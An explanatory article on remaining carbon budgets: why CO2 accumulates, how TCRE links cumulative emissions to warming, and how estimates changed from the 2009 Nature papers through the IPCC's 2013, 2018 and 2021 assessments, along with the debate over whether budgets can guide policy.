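# Translating a global temperature limit into a remaining carbon budget

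## What a carbon budget is and why CO2 allows one

A remaining carbon budget is the net amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit from a stated date while keeping global warming within a chosen limit, with a stated likelihood. Climate scientists worked out the basis for these budgets in 2009, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has since published its own estimates. Budgets are useful because they convert a limit on global temperature, which no government controls, into a limit on tonnes of CO2, which governments can count, tax and restrict.

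### The temperature limit

The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. It does not specify a quantity of emissions or a probability of staying within those limits.

Anyone who wants a budget therefore has to choose a temperature limit (mostly 1.5°C or 2°C), a likelihood, and a definition of reaching the limit. The Agreement left that definition open too, as Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. "Pre-industrial" also needs dates. The IPCC uses the average temperature of 1850–1900 as a stand-in, although the planet probably warmed a little between 1750 and 1850. This is a convention, and Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2017) instead measured from 1880–1920 in *Young People's Burden*.

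One hot year does not count as passing the limit. Forster and colleagues put 2024 at 1.51°C above the 1850–1900 average and 2025 at 1.39°C. Human influence on the climate did not shrink by that difference, because natural swings such as El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, push single years above or below the underlying trend. Three years are also too few. In January 2026 the European weather centre ECMWF announced the first three-year period with an average of 1.5°C, but the Paris limit refers to an average over decades, according to Cyprus Mail's *2025 was the worlds third warmest year on record* (2026). A table from POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, classes a single year above 1.5°C as an early signal and only a twenty-year average above it as reaching the Paris threshold.

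Nobody can calculate a twenty-year average for the present until about ten more years have passed. Climate scientists instead estimate human-induced warming, the part of observed warming that people have caused, excluding natural variation. Forster and colleagues estimate that it was 1.37°C in 2025 and averaged 1.24°C over the decade 2016–2025. Budgets start from human-induced warming because emissions cannot account for the rest.

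### Why CO2 and not methane

CO2 allows a budget because it accumulates. Chemical reactions in the air do not destroy it, and although carbon moves between the air, the ocean, and the plants and soils on land, a large part of what people add stays in the air for centuries. The IPCC chapter that contains its budget estimates, *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks* (Canadell, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021), reports that people emitted 10.9 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) a year in 2010–2019. Of that carbon, 46% stayed in the air, vegetation on land stored 31% and the ocean took up 23%.

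Unlike CO2, methane breaks down by reacting with other molecules in the air, and most of a year's emissions disappear within a couple of decades. Suppose a source releases one million tonnes of methane every year and, for simplicity, that a tenth of the methane in the air breaks down each year. The amount in the air climbs towards ten million tonnes and stays there, because breakdown then matches release. After a century the source has released a hundred million tonnes, but the air holds about ten million, practically the same as after fifty years. The yearly rate is therefore a much better guide to the warming than the running total, and if the source closes, most of its contribution fades. A fixed methane budget would mean little, because the same total causes very different peak warming depending on how fast people release it.

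Like CO2, nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertiliser, lasts long enough to contribute cumulatively to warming, as Canadell and colleagues note. Aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust, mostly cool the planet and drop out of the air quickly. Budget calculations combine the temperature effects of everything other than CO2 into a net figure called non-CO2 warming. They set aside part of the permitted warming for it, then convert the remainder into tonnes of CO2.

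### Why each tonne adds about the same warming

A carbon budget is usable only if total CO2 emissions largely determine the warming, whatever path emissions took to reach that total. The fact that CO2 accumulates doesn't guarantee this, because several of the relationships linking emissions to temperature are nonlinear.

The heat-trapping effect of CO2 grows with the logarithm of its concentration. Each doubling adds the same amount of heating, about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface according to Hansen and colleagues. Going from 280 parts per million, roughly the pre-industrial level, to 560 is one doubling. A further 280, to 840, adds just under 60% as much heating as the first 280 did. If nothing else changed, each additional tonne of CO2 emitted would cause less warming than the one before.

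The weakening of natural sinks counteracts this. Seawater stores CO2 mainly as dissolved salts, and its capacity to store more falls as it absorbs CO2. Warmer water also holds less gas, and a warm surface layer mixes less with the water below. So the ocean and the land take up a smaller share of each new tonne, and more of it stays in the air to trap heat. In climate models, about 53% of all the CO2 emitted is still in the air when its concentration has doubled. If that share rose to about 67% at a tripling, it would cancel the logarithmic effect entirely. A smaller rise would suffice, because the ocean also becomes less effective at drawing heat away from the surface. The studies that Canadell and colleagues review agree that this compensation explains the near-constant ratio of warming to cumulative emissions. Most of the weakening is still to come. Over the past six decades, the share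 of emissions that stayed in the air changed little, averaging about 44%, because the sinks grew along with emissions.

After emissions stop, the deep ocean keeps absorbing heat for centuries because it warms far more slowly than the surface. But it absorbs heat more and more slowly, which on its own would let the surface warm further. Meanwhile, the ocean and land keep absorbing CO2, so less of it remains in the atmosphere to trap heat. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) describes the constant relation between emissions and temperature as depending on the approximate cancellation of these effects. Any remaining warming or cooling is called the zero emissions commitment (ZEC). The IPCC's central estimate for it is zero, but some change either way is a real possibility.

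This is consistent with equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 once the climate has fully adjusted. Hansen and colleagues use the standard value of about 3°C, far more than the warming at the moment CO2 reaches double its starting level. The rest of the warming would follow if the concentration stayed doubled, as the definition assumes. But people would have to keep emitting CO2 to hold it there, because the sinks would otherwise draw it down.

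It is still somewhat unclear why the cancellation is so close. Canadell and colleagues point to the ocean, where the same circulation carries both heat and carbon downwards. In some detailed models, however, the flows of heat and carbon into the ocean do not change together, and uptake by the land also matters, so this explanation is probably incomplete. The proportionality is better established than its explanation, because it appears in simple equations, models of intermediate complexity and full Earth system models.

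### Putting a number on it

The ratio has a name, the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, or TCRE. It is the warming that CO2 causes per unit of CO2 emitted in total, and it leaves out the warming from everything else. It breaks down into quantities that climate scientists estimate separately:

**TCRE = transient climate response × airborne fraction ÷ pre-industrial carbon in the air**

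The transient climate response is the warming reached when the CO2 concentration has doubled after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. The airborne fraction is the share of all CO2 emitted to date that is still in the air. Together they give the warming per unit of carbon emitted. Before industry, the air held 280 parts per million of CO2, which at about 2.12 GtC per part per million is roughly 590 GtC. Doubling CO2 means adding that much again. If 53% of emissions stay in the air, people have to emit 590 ÷ 0.53, or about 1,110 GtC, to double it. The warming at that point is, by definition, the transient climate response, for which Canadell and colleagues give a best estimate of 1.8°C. Dividing 1.8°C by 1,110 GtC gives about 1.6°C per 1,000 GtC.

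Their own assessment, which also uses expert judgement about processes that models leave out, is 1.65°C, with a likely range of 1.0°C to 2.3°C. The range is wide largely because it is uncertain how sensitive the climate is and how much carbon the land will absorb.

These figures are per tonne of carbon. Budgets usually come in tonnes of CO2, which weigh more because each carbon atom carries two oxygen atoms with it. One GtC equals 3.664 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2), so 1,000 GtC is 3,664 GtCO2, and the conversion runs:

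1.65°C ÷ 3.664 = 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2

The same division turns the likely range into 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The step is easy to miss, and someone who reads 1.65°C as the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 will calculate a budget nearly four times too small.

Carbon budgets cannot start from the temperature of a single year. At 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, the drop from 1.51°C in 2024 to 1.39°C in 2025 corresponds to about 270 GtCO2. A budget based on raw yearly temperatures would have grown by that much over a year in which people emitted about another 42 GtCO2.

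Canadell and colleagues have high confidence that TCRE stays constant up to at least 1,500 GtC of cumulative emissions and medium confidence up to 3,000 GtC. By the end of 2025 people had emitted roughly 720 GtC since 1850, so budgets for 1.5°C or 2°C are well inside that range. They also expect the relation to break down at extremely high and extremely low yearly emission rates. A budget doesn't strictly require a constant TCRE. *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020) points out that a cumulative account needs only that the same total leads to the same warming by any path. A constant TCRE makes the conversion from temperature limit to budget much easier, however, because it reduces it to a division.

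### Total budgets, remaining budgets and yearly accounts

A total carbon budget counts all emissions since the start of the industrial period, while a remaining budget counts only those from a recent date onwards. Canadell and colleagues estimate that people emitted 2,390 GtCO2 from 1850 to 2019. They put the remaining budget from the start of 2020 at 500 GtCO2 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The total budget was thus about 2,890 GtCO2, and people had used more than four-fifths of it by the start of 2020.

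Most policy discussion uses the remaining budget, which also has a technical advantage. The estimate of past emissions is uncertain by about 240 GtCO2 in either direction, almost half of what was left for 1.5°C. Starting from recent warming and calculating how much more CO2 would bring warming to the limit avoids most of that error. However, a remaining budget means little without its start date, because every year of emissions at the 2025 rate removes another 42 GtCO2.

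A budget's likelihood, such as the "even chance" here, is the stated chance of staying within the limit if the world keeps to the budget. It covers only the uncertainties included in the estimate, which in the IPCC's table are those in TCRE. It does not cover possible errors in the measured warming to date or in projections of future methane.

Scientists also use the term "carbon budget" for an account of past carbon flows. The Global Carbon Budget, which the research network Global Carbon Project updates every year, covers how much carbon people released from fossil fuels and cleared land, and how much ended up in the air, the ocean and vegetation. The split of 46%, 31% and 23% above is an account of this kind. Such an account sets no allowance for future emissions, although Forster and colleagues use CO2 emissions figures from the Global Carbon Budget when they update the remaining budget.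 A headline about "the carbon budget" can refer to either.

### What follows from proportionality

If warming depends on the total, it hardly matters where a tonne of CO2 comes from. The gas mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Poland and a tonne from a cleared forest in Brazil have the same effect on global temperature. Local warming also rises roughly in line with total global emissions, although *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (2024) finds that this relationship holds less well in the Arctic and in places where aerosol pollution differs between scenarios.

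The date of an emission also makes little difference to the warming it eventually causes. After a sudden release of 100 GtC, about nine years of emissions at the rate of the 2010s, the global temperature takes roughly ten years to respond, and it responds faster to smaller releases. A tonne emitted in 2026 and a tonne emitted in 2036 therefore contribute about equally to the temperature of 2060. A global budget can be divided among countries or years because moving a tonne from one share to another leaves the warming about the same, but this does not determine how large each share should be.

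Warming stops only when net CO2 emissions reach zero. At 42 GtCO2 a year and 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, CO2 alone adds about 0.19°C per decade. Halving emissions would halve that rate but not stop the warming. Holding warming to any limit, whether 1.5°C, 2°C or 3°C, therefore requires net-zero CO2 emissions; a higher limit only allows more CO2 to be emitted first. At net zero, people may still emit some CO2 if they remove an equal amount from the air and store it.

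Removing CO2 can also bring temperature back down after an overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds the limit, but warming is less closely proportional to cumulative emissions in this case. Canadell and colleagues report that emitting 100 GtC or more raises atmospheric CO2 about 4% (±3 percentage points) more than removing the same amount lowers it. Their evidence on temperature is mixed. In one set of simulations, warming per tonne was about 10% higher after the switch from emitting to removing, while another showed no such difference for overshoots of up to about 300 GtC. In models with a lot of delayed warming still to come, temperature can keep rising for a time after net emissions turn negative.

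## The first budgets, from the 2009 papers to the IPCC report of 2018

Before 2009, climate targets mostly concerned yearly emissions or the concentration at which greenhouse gases should level off. That year *Nature* published three papers that focused on total emissions instead. All three found that the total largely determines the warming, but they measured different things, so their main figures are easy to confuse.

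### Three papers in *Nature*

Myles Allen, a climate physicist at Oxford, and colleagues estimated the peak global temperature that would follow from a given total of CO2 emissions. They ran simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle, constrained by observations and by projections from more detailed models, over a broad range of emission paths. A total of 1,000 GtC, which they called the trillionth tonne of carbon, gave a most likely peak of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a 5–95% range of 1.3°C to 3.9°C. People had already emitted about half of that total, and how quickly they emitted the rest made very little difference to the peak.

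This estimate covers warming from CO2 alone. "Most likely" here means the single most probable value. The range stretches much further above 2°C than below it, so the chance of passing 2°C after the trillionth tonne is probably more than even.

Damon Matthews and colleagues estimated the warming per tonne directly in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*. Earlier model experiments had pointed to a near-constant ratio, so the group divided warming by cumulative emissions and treated the result, essentially TCRE, as a property of the climate. From observations, they estimated 1.0°C to 2.1°C per 1,000 GtC, which implies a total budget for 2°C of about 950 to 2,000 GtC, again for CO2 alone. Allen's result, 2°C per 1,000 GtC, is close to the top of the range, but it describes the eventual peak, whereas the Matthews ratio describes the warming when emissions reach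 the total. The two would be the same quantity only if the zero emissions commitment were exactly zero.

Neither paper shows how much CO2 can be emitted for a chosen risk of exceeding a temperature limit once methane and the other influences are included. Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2009) addressed this question in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*. They used MAGICC, a simplified climate model fast enough to run millions of times. They varied 82 of its more than 400 parameters and favoured the combinations that best reproduced temperatures since 1850, the heat that the ocean gained between 1961 and 2003, and estimates of how strongly each gas and aerosol affected the planet's heat balance in 2005. From these they drew 600 combinations and paired each at random with one of ten versions of the carbon cycle. Then they ran about a thousand emission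 scenarios through all 600. They took the share of a scenario's runs that went above 2°C during the twenty-first century as its probability of exceeding the limit.

| CO2 emitted 2000–2049 (GtCO2) | Chance of exceeding 2°C, main estimate | Range across estimates of climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 886 | 20% | 8–37% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 10–42% |
| 1,158 | 33% | 16–51% |
| 1,437 | 50% | 29–70% |

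The budget depended heavily on how much risk the reader would accept. Accepting a 50% chance of exceeding the temperature limit, rather than 25%, added about 440 GtCO2, or twelve years of emissions at the rate of the time. The last column comes from repeating the calculation with other published estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity. Keeping to 1,000 GtCO2 could carry a risk of one in ten or of more than four in ten, depending on which estimate is right.

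Meinshausen and colleagues also tested whether emissions in a single year could predict peak warming. Emissions in 2050 predicted it well, at least in the lower-emission scenarios, but emissions in 2020 did not, because scenarios with similar emissions that year led to very different amounts of warming.

Their budget ends in 2049, so it is not a remaining budget in today's sense. It is compatible with the temperature limit only if emissions after that date are very low. In the pathway illustrating the Potsdam Institute's *On the way to phasing out emissions*, emissions total 1,000 GtCO2 in the first half of the century, and net emissions are close to zero afterwards.

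The time window also matters for comparing the papers. Meinshausen and colleagues report that Allen's group found that emitting 2,050 to 2,100 GtCO2 from 2000 onwards would most likely cause 2°C of warming from CO2 alone. In the group's idealised scenarios that matched this total, emissions from 2000 to 2050 were 1,550 to 1,950 GtCO2. For the same period, Meinshausen and colleagues gave a budget of 1,440 GtCO2 for an even chance of staying below 2°C. Much of the difference probably comes from other greenhouse gases, which Allen's group left out. Meinshausen and colleagues expected those gases to make up about a third of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2050, measured by their warming effect over a century.

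They also compared the budget with proven reserves, the coal, oil and gas that companies and states could profitably extract. Burning all these reserves would release about 2,800 GtCO2. People had already emitted 234 GtCO2 of the 1,000 GtCO2 budget between 2000 and 2006, and the remaining 766 GtCO2 was little more than a quarter of what the reserves would release.

### The Fifth Assessment budgets

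The IPCC took up the idea in its Fifth Assessment Report, which it published in stages during 2013 and 2014. The IPCC listed budgets from two start dates, 1870 and 2011. Its most detailed climate models gave these results, in GtCO2:

| Limit and start date | 66% of simulations stay below | 50% stay below | 33% stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, from 1870 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,550 |
| 1.5°C, from 2011 | 400 | 550 | 850 |
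| 2°C, from 1870 | 2,900 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| 2°C, from 2011 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,500 |

The percentages are shares of simulations. When emissions reached the total in the 66% column, about two thirds of the simulations were still below the limit. The IPCC warned readers not to equate this share with the likelihoods elsewhere in its report, which also allow for uncertainties that climate models do not capture.

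Subtracting each remaining budget from the matching total should give the same figure in every row, the amount people had emitted before 2011, but the results range from 1,700 to 1,900 GtCO2. Rounding to the nearest 50 explains only part of that range. Past emissions probably differed between the models, which matters much more for a remaining budget of 400 GtCO2 than for a total of 2,900.

The IPCC's 2013 summary of the physical science, which the blog Desdemona Despair reproduced, gives 2°C budgets that count warming from CO2 alone. They are about 1,000 GtC (3,660 GtCO2) for a chance above 66% of staying within the limit and 1,210 GtC (4,430 GtCO2) for a chance above 50%. The second figure is 2°C divided by a TCRE of 1.65°C per 1,000 GtC. The corresponding budgets in the table are lower, at 2,900 and 3,000 GtCO2, because they also account for non-CO2 warming.

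The other gases and aerosols appear to have reduced the budget by about 760 GtCO2, or a fifth, at 66% likelihood, and by 1,430 GtCO2 at 50%. Methane's effect cannot double from one likelihood to another, so something else must differ between the two sets of figures. The CO2-only budgets are spread as widely as they would be if the IPCC had used its whole assessed range for TCRE, whereas the spread among individual climate models was much narrower. The reduction therefore seems to combine the effect of the other gases with a change of method, and the IPCC's figures do not show how much is due to each.

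### Passing a limit and staying below it

The budgets in that table come from simulations in which emissions kept rising, so they differ slightly from what a government would want to know. The IPCC recorded the cumulative CO2 emissions when simulated warming crossed the limit, with the other gases following RCP8.5, its highest emission scenario. Climate scientists call this a threshold exceedance budget. In most of these simulations, emissions and warming continued afterwards.

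A threshold avoidance budget counts the CO2 that people emit until warming peaks, in scenarios where the peak stays below the limit. The IPCC also calculated these budgets, using MAGICC and a large collection of scenarios for cutting emissions. For 2°C, counting from 2011, it found 750 to 1,400 GtCO2 among scenarios that stayed below the limit in more than 66% of runs, compared with an exceedance budget of 1,000. For 1.5°C at 50%, it found 550 to 600, compared with an exceedance budget of 550.

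The two budgets differ for physical reasons. Warming lags behind emissions by some years, so a world that is still emitting heavily when it crosses 1.5°C will warm further from CO2 already in the air. Emissions would have to stop a little sooner to avoid crossing, which makes the avoidance budget smaller. But a world that cuts CO2 hard usually cuts methane too, which leaves more of the permitted warming for CO2. It also burns less coal and so loses some of the cooling from aerosols, which leaves less. The net effect depends on the scenario.

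An avoidance budget also reflects which scenarios modellers happened to write, as well as how the climate responds. A scenario in the "more than 66%" group might have stayed below 2°C in 67% of runs or in 95%. Scenarios with a wide safety margin emitted less CO2 than the limit would have allowed, which reduces the lower end of the budget range.

### Restarting the count from observed warming

By about 2015 the budget for 1.5°C no longer made sense. The Fifth Assessment had estimated that total emissions since 1870 could reach 615 GtC with warming staying below 1.5°C in 66% of simulations, and people had emitted 545 GtC by the end of 2014. The remaining 70 GtC, about 256 GtCO2, would last less than seven years at the current rate of emissions.

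Glen Peters, a climate researcher at the Norwegian institute CICERO, checked this with rounded numbers in *Did 1.5°C suddenly get easier?* (September 2017). He took warming to be about 1°C and rising by at most 0.25°C per decade, so the remaining half a degree would take about twenty years. With emissions of 40 GtCO2 a year, that gives a budget of 800 GtCO2, three times the IPCC figure.

The comparison is a little unfair, since using up a 66% budget means that a third of the simulations have already passed 1.5°C, not that warming reaches 1.5°C that year. But even a one-in-three chance of half a degree of warming in seven years was hard to believe when the observed trend was about 0.2°C per decade.

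Millar, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, in *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C* (2017), traced the problem to the models' simulation of the recent past. On average, the simulations did not reach cumulative emissions of 545 GtC until after 2020, although actual emissions had reached that total by the end of 2014. When they did reach it, the simulated human-induced warming was more than 0.3°C above the 0.93°C that Millar and colleagues estimated for 2015. Each error was within the range of uncertainty, but together they removed most of a small remaining budget.

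The group therefore ignored what the models had simulated before the present decade. They started from observed human-induced warming of about 0.9°C, which left 0.6°C, and used the models only to calculate how much more CO2 could be emitted within that margin. Further warming stayed within 0.6°C in 66% of the models for emissions of up to 204 GtC, and in half of them for up to 223 GtC. The 66% figure is equivalent to about 750 GtCO2, compared with the earlier 256 GtCO2.

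The models' excess of 0.3°C accounts for most of this increase of about 490 GtCO2. If 750 GtCO2 goes with 0.6°C of warming from all causes, then 0.3°C corresponds to nearly 400 GtCO2.

Part of the correction might be temporary. Millar and colleagues point out that the models warmed quickly after 2000 partly because the scenarios assumed a fast decline in cooling aerosols. They could not tell whether that decline would still happen. If it did, the delayed warming would use up some of the budget that the correction had added.

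Millar and colleagues also tried a second method, using a simple model and a policy that adjusts emissions perfectly as the climate's response becomes clearer. This gave a middle estimate of 370 GtC up to 2100, and values below 250 GtC or above 540 GtC were unlikely. Temperatures could exceed 1.5°C in mid-century if they returned to that level by 2100. The assumption of perfect adjustment is generous, and Peters doubted that the likelihoods were comparable with those of the other budgets. The result also depended on the assumed climate sensitivity. When Millar and colleagues raised the lower ends of the likely ranges, from 1.0°C to 1.3°C for the transient climate response and to 2.0°C for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the upper figure fell from 540 to 400 GtC.

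The group's 66% budget rose from 204 to 242 GtC when the other gases followed RCP2.6, a scenario of strong emission cuts. Peters read the higher figure as an avoidance budget, for staying below 1.5°C, and could not see why it was larger than the exceedance budget, for passing 1.5°C. Earlier work, including some by the group, had found that avoidance budgets were smaller.

Part of the answer is how Millar and colleagues define the number. They still count emissions up to a threshold, and the number is larger because the other gases warm the planet less in RCP2.6. The figure also deserves less weight than the rest. The accepted manuscript's abstract gives a rounded 240 GtC, but the abstract on the journal's page for *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C* no longer includes it. That page carries notice of an author correction from May 2018.

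### The 2018 report and the choice of thermometer

At the Paris conference, governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. The resulting report, *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (2018), also began from observed warming and calculated how much more CO2 would bring the world to the limit. The IPCC kept its earlier range for TCRE, the warming caused by each tonne of CO2, and mainly changed the starting point of the calculation.

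It then had to define "global temperature". Climate models calculate air temperature just above the surface everywhere on Earth. Long observational records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface, because ships and buoys have measured the water for much longer and more reliably. In models, the air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water. The older records also have gaps, including in the fast-warming Arctic.

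The IPCC estimated that warming in the decade 2006–2015 was 0.97°C, measured by air temperature over both land and sea, which left 0.53°C before 1.5°C. The record that combines air temperature over land with sea surface temperature gave 0.87°C. That left 0.63°C and, as the IPCC noted, a larger remaining budget.

The IPCC published budgets for both. The table below compares them with the earlier estimates for 1.5°C, all in GtCO2 from the start of 2018. Carbon Brief's *Why the IPCC 1.5C report expanded the carbon budget* restates the Fifth Assessment budget at 66%, and the table uses that figure. The 50% figure beside it and both figures for Millar and colleagues are the original budgets minus about 40 GtCO2 for each year between their start dates and 2018.

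| Estimate | 66% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Assessment, simulated warming | 120 | about 270 |
| Millar and colleagues, observed warming | about 650 | about 740 |
| 2018 report, air temperature everywhere | 420 | 580 |
| 2018 report, air over land and water at sea | 570 | 770 |

The choice of temperature measure alone changed the budget by 190 GtCO2 for a 50% chance of staying within the limit and by 150 GtCO2 for a 66% chance, or around four years of global emissions. These differences are close to what TCRE implies. At 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, a tenth of a degree corresponds to about 220 GtCO2, and additional non-CO2 warming presumably takes up some of that.

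The last two rows describe the same planet and the same past emissions, and differ only in how they measure warming. The Paris Agreement does not specify which measure its limits refer to. Millar and colleagues' result is closer to the last row, as expected, because they also started from the lower observed warming.

Nic Lewis (2018), an independent researcher often critical of the IPCC, estimated a larger effect in a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog. He attributed about 540 GtCO2 of the increase in the budget since the Fifth Assessment to the switch from simulated to observed warming. He assigned half of that, 270 GtCO2, to the change of temperature measure and the other half to the particular models behind the old budgets, which had simulated more warming by 2010 than the full set of models available to the IPCC. His 270 GtCO2 is not directly comparable with the IPCC's 150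 to 190 because he was dividing up the whole change between two reports and his estimate includes the effect of gaps in the observational record.

Measured by air temperature, as in the models, the 66% budget for 1.5°C rose from 120 to 420 GtCO2. The increase of 300 GtCO2 is about seven years of emissions. It looks dramatic because, as Carbon Brief points out, most of the warming up to 1.5°C has already happened, so the remaining budget is small and sensitive to method. Adding 300 GtCO2 to the Fifth Assessment's 2°C budget, which stood at roughly 720 GtCO2 by 2018, would have raised it by about 40%.

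These budgets can now be roughly checked against the warming since they were published. At about 42 GtCO2 a year, the Fifth Assessment's 50% budget would have run out around 2024. The 2018 report's budget would run out in about 2031 by air temperature and about 2036 by the combined record. The budget from Millar and colleagues would run out in about 2035. Human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025, 0.13°C above its 2016–2025 average, which corresponds to conditions around the middle of that decade. Another 0.13°C over a similar period would bring it to 1.5°C around 2030.

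On that evidence, the Fifth Assessment budget was too small, Millar and colleagues probably overcorrected, and the 2018 budget based on air temperature came closest. The test is imperfect because climate scientists have revised their records of past warming since 2018, and warming may speed up or slow down before it reaches the limit.

### Whether a number that moves can guide policy

Peters was not reassured by the larger budget in 2017, even though he himself had shown that the old one could not be right. He collected the published estimates for 1.5°C from 2016 to 2100, often by the same authors, and found that they ranged from −200 to +1,000 GtCO2. He concluded that the concept is "too uncertain to be of any practical use in policy".

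He also worried that the larger budget might be too large. If governments planned around it and learned five or ten years later that it was wrong, they might have lost any chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and perhaps to 2°C. If they planned around a budget that was too small, they would cut emissions sooner than necessary, which is expensive, but later governments could relax the cuts.

Upward revisions can also weaken the incentive to cut emissions. A carbon budget is supposed to put pressure on governments because it runs out. If the estimate grows when the budget is nearly used up, a government that did little looks no worse than one that cut emissions, and both learn that the next revision may help them again. When several budgets have been published, a government can also choose the one that suits it.

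Peters advised telling policymakers that they need net-zero emissions between 2050 and 2100, without giving them a budget. Oliver Geden, a political scientist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, had made a similar argument in 2016. He considered net-zero emissions the target in the Paris Agreement most able to guide policy. The target is attractive because a country, a city or a steel company can tell whether its emissions are heading for zero, and revising estimates of past warming does not change the answer.

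However, setting a net-zero date does not avoid the uncertainty. Emissions that fall in a straight line from 40 GtCO2 a year in 2015 total 700 GtCO2 if they reach zero in 2050 and 1,700 GtCO2 if they reach zero in 2100. The difference of 1,000 GtCO2 would cause about 0.45°C of warming and is larger than any of the revisions between 2013 and 2018. Choosing a date between the two with a temperature limit in mind requires a carbon budget, even if nobody publishes it.

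The range from minus 200 to 1,000 also overstates how far scientists disagreed about the climate. It combines budgets up to the moment of crossing 1.5°C with budgets up to 2100, which can be negative if people are expected to overshoot the limit and then remove more CO2 than they emit. The budgets also differ in their likelihood of meeting the limit and in their assumptions about methane and aerosols. Scientists who agreed on every physical quantity could therefore have published budgets hundreds of GtCO2 apart.

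Climate scientists who defend budgets reply that the changes have identifiable causes, and that readers could see which component had changed if every estimate stated the same ones separately. In 2019 a group of them proposed a framework of five such components. The history up to 2018 supports their argument fairly well. The largest causes of the increase were the starting level of warming, the temperature measure and the emissions already counted, while the warming per tonne did not change. A government can settle several of these matters in advance by writing the start date, the likelihood and the temperature measure into its target.

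Lewis could attribute much of the increase to specific causes, including lower projected non-CO2 warming, but he allowed for other factors that he could not identify. The explanation also would not have helped a parliament that could no longer change its plans. If it had written its country's share of the 120 GtCO2 into law at the start of 2018, it would have learned in October that the global budget was three and a half times as large, or nearly five times as large if warming over the oceans was measured by water temperature.

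## The IPCC's 2021 budget, term by term

The 2019 framework, which splits the budget into separate components, came from Rogelj, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets*. The IPCC used it for the budgets in its Sixth Assessment Report, whose volume on the physical science appeared in 2021. With emissions since the reference period as an extra term, the formula is:

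**Remaining budget = (limit − warming to date − future non-CO2 warming − ZEC) ÷ TCRE − Earth system feedbacks − recent emissions**

The terms in brackets are in degrees. Together they give the warming that further CO2 emissions can cause before the world reaches the limit, and dividing that warming by TCRE converts it into tonnes. The last two terms are already in tonnes. Earth system feedbacks are responses to warming, such as carbon release from thawing permafrost, that the models behind TCRE do not include.

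The formula applies at the moment when net CO2 emissions reach zero. Cumulative emissions then stop growing, so the budget is the amount of CO2 that people can emit before warming roughly peaks. This definition avoids the difficulties with the older exceedance and avoidance budgets.

### The warming left for CO2

Governments choose the temperature limit, so scientists only have to make sure that the limit and the warming to date use the same baseline and the same measure of temperature.

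Canadell and colleagues used 1.07°C for warming to date. This is the human-induced rise in air temperature over land and sea between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66%.

In 2018 the IPCC published separate budgets for air temperature and for the combined record, but in 2021 it published only one set. By then it had concluded that long-term changes in the two measures differ by at most 10%, with low confidence about which rises faster. The choice of measure still matters, because 10% of 1.07°C is about 0.11°C, which corresponds to nearly 240 GtCO2.

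Future non-CO2 warming is the warming that other greenhouse gases and aerosols will add between 2010–2019 and when CO2 emissions reach net zero. Their earlier effect is already included in the 1.07°C. The term is positive even in scenarios with deep emissions cuts, because cutting aerosols removes their cooling effect and lower methane emissions offset only part of that loss. Rogelj and colleagues also note that nobody has found an obvious way to completely eliminate several important sources of these gases.

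Canadell and colleagues estimated the non-CO2 term from the low-emission scenarios that modellers had collected for the 2018 report. They ran the scenarios through a new version of MAGICC, the simplified climate model that Meinshausen and colleagues had used in 2009, after adjusting it to match the Sixth Assessment's findings on climate and carbon. They compared each scenario's non-CO2 warming at net zero with its total further warming and fitted a line through the middle of the results. The other gases and aerosols add about 0.1°C to 0.2°C, and more under a higher temperature limit.

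That estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The temperature response to a given change in methane or aerosols is uncertain by about 0.1°C in either direction. The scenarios also differ by at least another 0.1°C either way, because some assume much deeper cuts in these emissions than others. Researchers revised the whole term in 2023.

Rogelj and colleagues say this method works provided that non-CO2 warming levels off or declines once CO2 emissions reach net zero, as it does in the scenarios. If methane emissions kept rising after that, the further warming would also reduce the budget.

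The ZEC, the warming or cooling still to come after CO2 emissions stop, has a central value of zero and a likely range of ±0.19°C. This range is for 50 years after emissions stop, roughly the time between net zero in ambitious scenarios and the end of the century, and it is narrower over shorter periods. In experiments where emissions rise and fall gradually, much of the effect has already happened by the time emissions reach zero, so 0.19°C may overstate what is still to come in practice.

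### Converting degrees into tonnes

The likelihoods in the IPCC's budgets come mostly from the likely range for TCRE, 0.27°C to 0.63°C per 1,000 GtCO2, so they depend on how Canadell and colleagues arrived at that range.

Canadell and colleagues combined their estimate of the transient climate response, 1.8°C ± 0.4°C, with an airborne fraction of 53% ± 6 percentage points. The margin on the airborne fraction is already twice the spread among the latest climate models. This gave a 5–95% range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C, which should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. They kept those end points but called the range only "likely", because the calculation did not cover every part of the Earth system. In the budget calculation, they gave the range about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

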